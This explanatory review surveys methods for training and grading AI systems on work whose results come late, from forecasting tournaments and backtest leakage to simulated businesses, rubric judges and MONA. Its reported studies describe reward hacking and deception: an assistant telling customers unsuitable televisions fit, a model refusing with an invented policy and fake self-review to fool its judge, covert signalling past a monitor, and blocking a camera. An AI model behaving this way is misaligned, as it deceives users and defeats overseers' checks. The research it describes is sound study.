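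Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may agree on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and none of them would gain by switching to a different number alone. But if the others know that one forecaster always does the serious work, and expect their own careful work to lead to the same answer, only the agreement on 500 million is stable. The method therefore needs at least some people who care about being right for its own sake.

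A forecaster who knows something that the other group doesn't also has a reason to leave it out. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A large group doesn't help an engineer whose unusual view comes from better judgement. If she expects the sea to rise by 60 centimetres but thinks the other group will follow the official figure of 30, she does best by reporting something close to 30.

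In Karger and colleagues' main experiment, 1,284 people predicted ten quantities a few weeks ahead, such as the oil price and the number of new Covid cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups, promising one group prizes for accuracy, another prizes for being close to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the rest a lottery. On a standardised measure where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for those rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the lottery group. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast instead of its midpoint, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding closeness to the panel.

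The experiment left out the hardest part of the problem, which is that on an unanswerable question each group can only try to match the other. Here, the superforecasters expected the organisers to score them against the real results, so anyone trying to match them was indirectly trying to predict those results.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters each estimate how many Americans would die of Covid under current policies and how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of 13 other policies or combinations. If the researchers had left out "immediately" and asked only for the number of deaths in the event of a mask mandate, forecasters might have given a high number because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying.

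The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, and on average they expected the best combination to save more than 40,000 lives that year. But they had drawn on the same kinds of published models and news, so they could have made the same mistakes. Their forecast of US deaths in 2021 could be checked, and it was far too low. The median was about 110,000, and the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The ranking could still be right. Later studies supported parts of it, such as the small benefit of banning large gatherings, but gave less support to the stay-at-home order, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs.

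### Forecasts of human extinction

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for forecasts about human extinction, where feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the method that year with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted other participants' estimates on questions that could not be settled in time to reward accuracy. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1% and the median expert at about 6%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

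Reciprocal scoring can't show which group was right. To score well, people should answer 6% if they are scored against the experts and 1% if they are scored against the superforecasters, whatever they believe. The method can show whether the groups understand each other's views, which is useful in a dispute. But an organiser who wants a single estimate has to decide which group to trust before scoring begins.

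### A market that settles itself

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a prediction market that can pay people without anyone observing the event. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, say 5%. It pays the last few people a flat fee and everyone else according to the final forecast.

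If the previous forecast was p, a person's own forecast is q, and the final one is r, the person earns

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose an engineer raises the estimated chance that the levees will fail from 20% to 30%. If the final forecast is 40%, she earns 0.08. If later engineers return it to 20%, she loses about 0.03. The final forecaster has seen everyone else's contribution, so their forecast should be the best available substitute for the truth. If everyone just repeats the previous forecast, they all earn nothing, whereas peer prediction can reward people for agreeing without adding information.

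Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if participants are rational, start from the same beliefs, and each have information that is independent of the others' once the truth is fixed. Many people must also come between each forecaster and the final one. Srinivasan and colleagues don't establish that real people would behave this way, and they say experiments on related methods have had mixed results.

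The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of the cruder approach of running an ordinary market and paying traders according to its final price. It compares such a market to a bubble, because the asset has no value apart from what other traders will pay. The organisers of one market on scientific replications settled it this way when the replications took too long, and its prices predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how they would trade if they knew their pay depended only on the price.

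### When the judges share a mistake

None of these methods can detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose each of three engineers has an 80% chance of being right about whether the soil can support the levees, and soil that can and soil that can't are equally likely. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 98.5%

If the engineers all relied on the same soil survey, and any error comes from that survey, the chance is still only 80%. They agree in both cases, so the city would pay them the same.

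The problem is likely to be worse if the judges are copies of one AI model, which a developer might use to grade thousands of memos cheaply. The copies had the same training, so they probably share most of their mistakes. Averaging their answers removes the slight random differences between them but not the mistakes they share.

Copies could also coordinate without communicating. An AI judge can predict what the other copies will say by considering what it would say itself, while a human engineer has to guess a colleague's answer. If one copy would give a certain answer after skimming the memo, the others probably would too, and reciprocal scoring would reward them all for not reading further. Karger and colleagues' solution, a forecaster whom the others know to be diligent, doesn't help if all the copies skip the same work.

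A mixture of human engineers and models from different developers would probably make fewer shared mistakes, though many of them will have learned from the same textbooks. The city could also give the judges different evidence. For instance, one could examine new soil samples while another reruns the storm model. The city could also include questions it can soon check, such as what the next soil borings will find, so that judges who follow the consensus lose money when it is wrong. But a judge who can tell which questions the city will check may work hard on those and still guess the consensus about 2046.

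## Learning from past records and simulated futures

Developers can use past events or simulate the years ahead to train a system on tasks whose results take years to appear. Both methods let them grade the system as soon as it finishes a task.

### Forecasting events that are already over

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a language model to forecast past events as if they were still to come. The training repeats four steps:

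1. Software freezes a collection of news articles at a past date and writes a yes-or-no question about something that should be settled later.
2. The model reads only articles published by that date, reasons about the question and gives a probability. It does this four times.
3. A second model, which can read later news but never sees the forecasts, determines what happened.
4. Each forecast p scores ln(p) if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't. The training software then reinforces the reasoning behind forecasts that beat the average of the four.

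Suppose the event happened and the model's four forecasts were 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Their scores are −0.69, −0.51, −0.36 and −0.22, with an average of −0.45. Training makes the model more likely to give the last two forecasts, which scored above average, and less likely to give the first two. One lucky guess can push the model in the wrong direction, but the scoring rule is proper, so honest probabilities score best over thousands of questions.

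The training used 5,120 questions, all about events after the model's original training data ended. On 293 other questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179. A model seven times its size, without this training, scored 0.211. On 500 questions written by the researchers' own software, the improvement was smaller, about 19%.

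*Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project that used questions from a prediction market. A 14-billion-parameter model matched or surpassed the accuracy of o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The researchers estimate that the model's bets on the market Polymarket would have returned over 10%, but they only simulated the bets and didn't have to find traders to take the other side.

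The forecasts in *Future-as-Label* looked only days or weeks ahead, and the method is hard to extend much further. The model must not already know the answers, so it can practise only on events that came after its training data. If those data end in early 2026, a developer working late that year has less than a year of usable outcomes. Practising twenty-year forecasts would require a model that knows nothing of events after about 2006. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that a model old enough not to know the answers would be too outdated to stand in for a current one.

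### How the answers leak in

A *backtest* is a test of a method on past data whose outcomes are known. *Leakage* occurs when information about the outcome reaches a model that is supposed to predict it.

Web searches restricted to pages from before a given date can still return later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from later, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. One search about North Korean missiles returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions for which pages revealed the answer, a model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24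 with clean pages and 0.11 with the leaky ones.

Leakage was more common for older questions, probably because the pages had had more time to be updated. On Google, 46% of the pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 questions. Leakage could be even worse in a backtest of flood advice from 2006.

Stricter filtering reduces leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that only 1.37% of 10,000 search results leaked after its filters, although a forecaster who read 70 results would still meet about one leaky page on average. Filters also can't undo a modern search engine's ranking, which can reflect later events. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018 (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, 2025), the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with Covid.

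The model's own memory is harder to filter. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models' inability to reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent.

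Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to distort a forecast's score. Suppose a forecast made without any such memory would be 40%, and the event happened. Its Brier score, or squared error, would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score drops to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie show that moving a forecast halfway to the truth always removes three quarters of its squared error.

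Researchers often look for leakage by comparing a model's results before and after its training cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (2025) did this with five AI trading agents built on GPT-4o, and all did much worse in late 2024 than in 2021. One agent's Sharpe ratio fell by 56%. The paper concludes that the agents were recognising patterns from their training data instead of forecasting.

That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it, because accuracy can also fall as a model's legitimate knowledge of the world goes stale after its training data end. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions whose answers came after their training data, so none could have memorised them. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which is the pattern that leakage would produce. Separating the two causes requires further evidence, such as results from a similar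 model whose training data don't contain the answers, or a sudden drop in accuracy exactly where the training data end. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models whose results had looked suspicious.

### Which questions and strategies get tested

The choice of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 can include this question only because she has died, since otherwise the answer would not be known until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set and 10% in another could, for similar reasons, be answered without real forecasting.

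Questions written from old news have another bias, because reporters rarely cover what didn't happen. Histories of flood defences probably share this bias. Many more people have written about the levees that failed in New Orleans than about levees that no storm has tested.

A timing error of a few hours can make a losing trading rule look profitable. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date alone, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the test was trading on news before it was published. With the correct times, and with trades made at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. Wang then ran six AI models through 91 backtests with correct times, and none showed a significant return beyond what its exposure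 to the market and to common investing styles would explain.

Few published studies document such safeguards fully. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 papers on AI trading that they had chosen by hand. None fully documented when its information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the stocks, what trading cost, or how they chose the version they reported. Of the 16 papers where memory was relevant, 11 didn't mention it. One system's developers chose its risk setting based on its returns in the test period. Without fuller documentation, readers can't tell whether the papers' results are wrong.

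### Plans that nobody tried

Even a backtest without leaks covers only what people actually did. This hardly matters for election forecasts, because a forecast in a backtest doesn't change who won. It hardly matters for small trades either. Wang's benchmark limits each order to 1% of a stock's average daily volume, so the old prices are a reasonable guide to what the order would have earned.

A flood adviser's recommendation changes what gets built, so past records don't show the results of every plan it might recommend. Suppose a developer trains an AI adviser on the choice New Orleans faced in the 1980s. The damage from Katrina can be used to grade a recommendation for the high-level plan, which was adopted, but no such result exists for the barriers. If the developer graded only the recommendations that match what a city did, the adviser would learn nothing about plans that cities didn't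 choose.

A more promising approach is to train a model to forecast how adopted plans turned out, then use its forecasts to compare new ones. But here too, wealth may affect both which plans are adopted and how they turn out, making expensive defences look better than they are. Only one option in a given choice can be carried out, so comparing the results of both requires simulating at least one.

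### Ninety days at a vegetable wholesaler

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) put an AI model in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for SMB Bench, a simulated wholesaler where decisions have delayed costs. Each simulated morning, the model can search the sales records, read suppliers' offers, place orders and write notes for the next day. It starts each day afresh, with only its notes and the business records. The software grades it once, after 90 simulated days, on the change in the business's value.

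The wholesaler sells to passing shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. When the shelves are empty, the sales records don't show what shoppers would have bought, so demand looks lower than it is. In some versions, restaurants and caterers that receive less than they ordered gradually order less. If deliveries to a customer fall 10% short for three weeks, the wholesaler loses two thirds of that customer's business. The buyer can prevent this by turning on "cover", which buys any missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

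Bansal and colleagues tested 16 leading models on six businesses under three conditions: normal trade, customers who react to shortfalls, and reacting customers plus a supplier that becomes unreliable on day 21. Each business looks the same under all three conditions on the first morning. Each model attempted every business three times under each condition, which produced 859 usable runs.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
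|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted rules based on wholesalers' practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra, the best AI model | $7,749 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the worst AI model | −$8,667 |

The fixed rule estimates demand from the last 14 days and orders enough from the cheapest supplier to meet it, plus a buffer of a day and a half. Only three of the 16 models beat it on average, and none did so reliably.

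The models often recorded a problem but did little about it. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models in 323 quarters with customers who react to shortfalls. In 69 of these quarters, the model wrote that its own short deliveries were shrinking its customers' orders. In only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7%) did it also protect all six customers within three mornings of writing that note. This figure somewhat understates the models' performance, because a model that protected its customers early had less left to diagnose. For example, GPT-6 Astra was already covering 93.5% of what these customers bought by day 14.

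Other failures are harder to excuse. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of its own estimate. After bad shortages, two of the strongest models wrote 50 notes calling for more stock but raised their orders in only eight cases. The researchers could replay those episodes with the extra orders in place, which no city can do with a storm, and the business's value rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of the quarter's sales.

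Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) obtained similar results with *CEO-Bench*, a simulated software company that an AI model runs for 500 days. Even in their best runs, only three models finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and none matched a set of fixed rules. In both projects, the simulator's designers may have had an advantage in writing the rules that the models had to beat.

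### Training from a saved morning

Because the simulator can restore any morning exactly, it can also help with credit assignment. Bansal and colleagues took a run by one of the leading models, picked a morning between days 60 and 85, and had a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, finish the quarter four times from there. All four attempts began with the same stock, cash and customers and faced the same later chance events, so any difference in profit came from the model's own choices. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it beat the original run's profit and 0 if it didn't. The training signal was

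(reward − average reward of the four) / average reward of the four

In one case, the original run had lost $3,632 over the quarter:

| Attempt from day 60 | Quarter's profit | Reward | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$2,725 | 1 | +1 |
| Second | −$2,883 | 1 | +1 |
| Third, which turned off cover | −$3,725 | 0 | −1 |
| Fourth, which ran out of cash | −$3,737 | 0 | −1 |

If only one attempt had won, it would have received +3 and the others −1. The model learns nothing when all four attempts win or all four lose, as happened at half of the 16 starting points.

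The researchers had first tried a simpler method, grading each morning's onion order by itself with an estimate of how good it was. Training raised this proxy score but lowered profit over the 90 days. The score left out how one order affects others. Onions share a truck and its minimum fee with other goods, unsold stock ages, and money spent on onions isn't available for anything else. Grading whole continuations to day 90 includes all of these effects.

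On a business the model had never seen, the new training changed its behaviour more clearly than its profit. The trained model turned off customers' cover once a quarter on average, down from 5.8 times, and lost more than $10,000 in one quarter out of twelve, down from three. It still lost $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model under the same instructions. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from about $700 worse to about $3,700 better. On the business used for development, the trained model did better only because one of the untrained model's runs failed early and was counted as a $25,000 loss.

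### Letting graders see a consequence first

A simulator can also show graders some of what happens after someone takes a system's advice. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained shopping assistants in simulated shops. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see which models have it.

When training rewarded the assistant for high ratings from customers right after the conversation, it learned to tell them that unsuitable televisions met their needs. Its ratings rose, but it became less useful. In the alternative, *hindsight simulation*, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and another language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has 8K. The customer rates the assistant only after seeing this result.

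The training used simulated customers, but 200 real people then tried the two assistants. They initially gave both similar ratings, 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once they learned whether their purchases met their needs, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. Buyers regretted 64% of purchases with the first assistant and 23% with the second. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase counts as −1 and the cheapest suitable one as 1, the first assistant averaged −0.16 and the second 0.43.

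The method works because the assistant's words can't alter the simulated result. For the same reason, it still works fairly well with a weak simulator, whose mistakes make the ratings less accurate but don't reward the assistant for sounding convincing. In one test, usefulness was −0.71 with immediate ratings, 0.18 when a large model simulated the results, and 0.12 when the assistant's own small model did.

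The city's engineers could borrow the idea by running a flood simulation of the memo's plan before grading it. The simulation should receive the levee heights and the gate's design but none of the memo's prose. The television case is easier, though, because somebody can look up whether a television has 8K. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in many stages, as a flood plan's do.

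### When the simulator is wrong

SMB Bench draws on public data and wholesalers' advice, but its designers still had to decide how customers react to short deliveries, and the results depend heavily on that decision. On one business, they gave the untrained model two new rules, to cover every customer from the first day and to hold only as much stock as it could sell before having to cut prices. Average profit rose by about $10,600 a quarter in the version where customers reacted to shortfalls but supplies were normal, and fell by about $9,300 where customers didn't react. A real wholesaler with forgiving customers could therefore lose money by following a buyer trained in a version where customers react, though it would find out within a few months.

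Flood simulators have similar gaps, and training can teach a system to favor plans that look better because of them. Suppose a simulator leaves out water seeping under levees, which investigators found was one cause of the levee failures during Katrina. One plan avoids soft ground and would save $100 million, both in the simulator and in reality. Another puts taller levees on soft ground. The simulator estimates that it would save $120 million, but it would really save $40 million. An adviser trained in this simulator learns to recommend the second plan. Simulating 100,000 storms instead of 100 makes the $120 million estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error, and longer training makes the adviser more likely to find plans that the simulator overvalues in this way.

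A simulator's design affects which strategies it rewards. CEO-Bench relies almost entirely on explicit rules because, according to its designers, an earlier benchmark used a language model to play a supplier, which could reward an agent for unrealistic promises. Explicit rules prevent an agent from succeeding through persuasion, but they can still omit real-world factors that affect the outcome.

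The engineers can check parts of a flood simulator against storms that its builders didn't use to tune it. They can also run plans through simulators from several teams and prefer a plan that does well in all of them, although the teams may share some mistakes. No past storm can test how the new gate will perform when it is old. There, the simulator's answer is only as reliable as its assumptions about soil, wear and sea level, and the engineers have to judge those assumptions in 2026 from much the same evidence they would have used for the memo.

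## Training AI systems on work that cannot be checked at completion

When neither past records nor a simulator can supply the outcome, a developer has to train an AI system on somebody's opinion of its finished work. In maths and programming, developers can instead use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which software compares the system's answer with a known one or runs its program through tests. The tests can be wrong, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a suite in actual use that passes some faulty programs. But developers have neither a known answer nor a test for a flood memo, a business plan or a research idea when the system finishes it.

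### What people prefer

One substitute for checking the outcome is to have people compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and training then adjusts the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The system can raise its score by doing better work or by making its work look better to a busy reader.

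*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that training on an imperfect reward can teach models to persuade human evaluators even when the models are wrong. The researchers used questions and programming tasks with known answers, so they could compare evaluators' beliefs with the truth.

The researchers also tried rewarding only correct work. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model wasn't rewarded for convincing explanations, so evaluators often said they were unsure. For the same reason, evaluators could rate a sound but poorly explained flood memo below a bad one.

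### Written criteria

Developers increasingly give an AI judge a list of criteria, or *rubric*, for each task. The judge decides whether the output meets each criterion, and the reward is

Σ (weight × 1 if met, 0 if not) / Σ weight

when all the weights are positive. Suppose a flood memo gets 5 points for citing soil tests, 3 for comparing three plans and 2 for giving the chance of a cost overrun. A memo that does the first two scores 0.8. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies such criteria to research plans. Its instructions tell the model not to claim results it doesn't have and not to praise its own plan.

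In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether higher scores mean better answers. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using a weak AI judge in some runs and a strong one in others. Three leading models that played no part in the training graded the same answers by the same criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge all three outside judges rejected.

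With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of what the model was learning from the weak judge was how to get credit it didn't deserve. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

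The judges accepted answers that met only half of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer never stated, or accepted answers that covered the right topic without making the right claim. A judge like this might accept a paragraph about soil as evidence that someone had tested the soil. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

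A strong judge also can't correct for what the criteria leave out. Even when a model was trained with a strong judge, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who rated the answers without any criteria preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Meeting a criterion often means including something, so the easiest way to meet more criteria is to write more. All these judges were AI models, so their preferences don't establish which answers were better.

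Developers can make the criteria harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the system does not always optimise for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed criteria before training begins. Either method might discourage padding in a flood memo, but neither gives the judge information about how the levees will perform.

### Judges that reason

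A judge that reasons at length before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated one capable model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard" and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, some with written reasoning and some without. They then used those judges to train other models.

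Judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold standard almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, but their results differed greatly when they were used for training. Models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the gold standard fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the fall, and giving the judge written criteria did not prevent it. Models trained with reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the gold standard as well.

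The better marks were undeserved. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these models and found the same trick throughout. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the model refused, citing an invented platform policy against writing essays. It also inserted text suggesting that its response had ended, followed by a favourable review of the refusal. The trick still worked after the researchers rewrote the gold standard's instructions to target it.

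The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a popular test, Arena-Hard. This small model beat the test's baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. Two other models trained in the same way did not do as well. A second AI judge, even a stronger one from another developer, is therefore not always an independent check.

Anyone would notice that the essay was missing. An equally effective trick in a flood memo might be much harder to spot because it could look like careful argument. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), AI models were more likely to abandon their answer when a user's objection contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. They kept correct answers more often than wrong ones, so their knowledge still had some effect.

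### How many mistakes training can tolerate

Training can work well with a judge that makes many mistakes, provided they are random. Suppose a judge passes a fraction ρ⁺ of bad memos and fails a fraction ρ⁻ of good ones. A good memo then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a bad one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that random errors shrink the training signal by this factor. If the judge is wrong about 20% of the memos of each kind, J is 0.6. Training is slower, but it still favours good memos.

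*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Bias is a systematic error that depends on something in the output, such as its format or a phrase the judge favours. A system can therefore learn to produce whatever the judge is biased towards, though it can't learn to make random noise raise its score.

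In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals, where the true answers are known, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. Moderate random errors only slowed the training. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

Training suffered lasting damage when the checker consistently accepted wrong answers. When it accepted near misses, the models learned to produce them, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer passed. Improvement then stalled, since almost everything earned the full reward. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models began writing code and making up its output. The checker's error rate at the start did not predict the damage, because a rare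 mistake can become common once the models learn to exploit it.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result, using real AI judges instead of artificial errors. The researchers trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks, then had three leading models score the results. One inexpensive judge produced, on average, 95% of the improvement that the best judge in each comparison did, for about 1% of what grading with the leading models would have cost. The researchers picked that judge after seeing the results. An even cheaper judge produced 82% on average, but only 46% on the full medical test.

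A judge's agreement with the leading models did not reliably predict how well it would train another model. One model scored 0.37 after training with GPT oss 20B as the judge and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT oss 20B had agreed more with the leading models. Training with a very weak judge could leave a model worse than before.

This tolerance may not extend to systematic errors. Real judges surely make some, so the experiments show that training can work despite them when the system doesn't learn to exploit them. But Plesner and colleagues did not specifically test for exploitable biases. Their final scores also came from AI models, which may share blind spots with the judges used in training, as happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

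### Research that its own experts rejected

Research ideas are a good test of open-ended work because some people have already thought about the same question for months. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the findings, and the graders knew the subject far better than ordinary reviewers would.

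Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and extra money for computing. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for things like a bug in the agents' software, a one-day extension and a request for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

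The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but gave up on them after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents replaced attractive claims with disappointing ones when experiments failed. So a system can be honest and technically skilled but still lack the judgement to know which question is worth pursuing or when the evidence is good enough.

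AI reviewers identified many of the faults in the agents' work that the authors later criticised. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but it listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended acceptance.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train much better researchers. They can't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Two papers are also a small sample. The authors knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers plan to repeat the test with more papers and newer models.

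### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Even a grader who judges each piece of work fairly well may miss a scheme that takes several steps. Suppose an AI adviser first writes a city's levee inspection rules and later designs levees that must pass them. The engineers grading its work give thorough rules 8 points and lenient rules 6. The levees then earn 5 points under the thorough rules and 10 under the lenient ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the points, so it favors the lenient rules, which lead to a total of 16 rather than 13.

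Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

while MONA favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + overseer's approval

In MONA, the approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. In the levee example, only the 8 points and the 6 are compared, so thorough rules score higher. The system can still learn long-range plans, but only ones whose value the overseer can see.

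Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them but did badly on proper tests. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve them. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the score, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could have without using nationality.

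In the last setting, a simple grid, the system was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Ordinary training taught the system to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice, but training with MONA did not.

Training with MONA reduces performance somewhat, because the system won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. The Go program AlphaGo once made a move that experts thought was a blunder until they saw how the game developed, and an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is unnecessary for current systems, and intend it for systems whose plans people can no longer understand well enough to evaluate.

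The method also depends on a good overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval in the grid experiment with approval from a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the system never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original experiment used about a million, so more training might close much of the gap.

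MONA offers little protection when the adviser hands in the whole memo at once. It removes the reward for schemes that span several steps, but the adviser can still gain by flattering or misleading the engineers within the memo. The engineers' approval is their forecast of 2046, and MONA can't make that forecast more accurate.

### How long an episode should last

A developer who wants good long-term results therefore faces a dilemma. If the flood adviser's reward depends on losses in 2046, training gives it an incentive to influence anything before then that could affect the figure, including inspections and the city's records. Basing the reward only on the engineers' grade at completion removes that incentive, but the adviser then learns only as much about the distant future as the engineers can foresee.

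Drexler prefers short episodes, with people comparing several options and revising the plan later. The MONA experiments support part of his case. They show that a system can do useful work towards a later goal without being rewarded for later results, and that shortening the period it is rewarded for can prevent some schemes.

His critics can also point to the MONA experiments. In the grid, the system needed a longer horizon to perform well when the overseer's forecasts were less accurate, but too long a horizon led it to block the camera. Short episodes therefore hurt performance most where outcomes are hardest to forecast, as in long-range strategy. This strengthens Ngo's doubt that a collection of bounded services could compete with a unified system. Ngo later also questioned whether short-sighted training reliably produces short-sighted systems. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that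 a model might pursue a multi-step scheme for reasons its training never directly rewarded.

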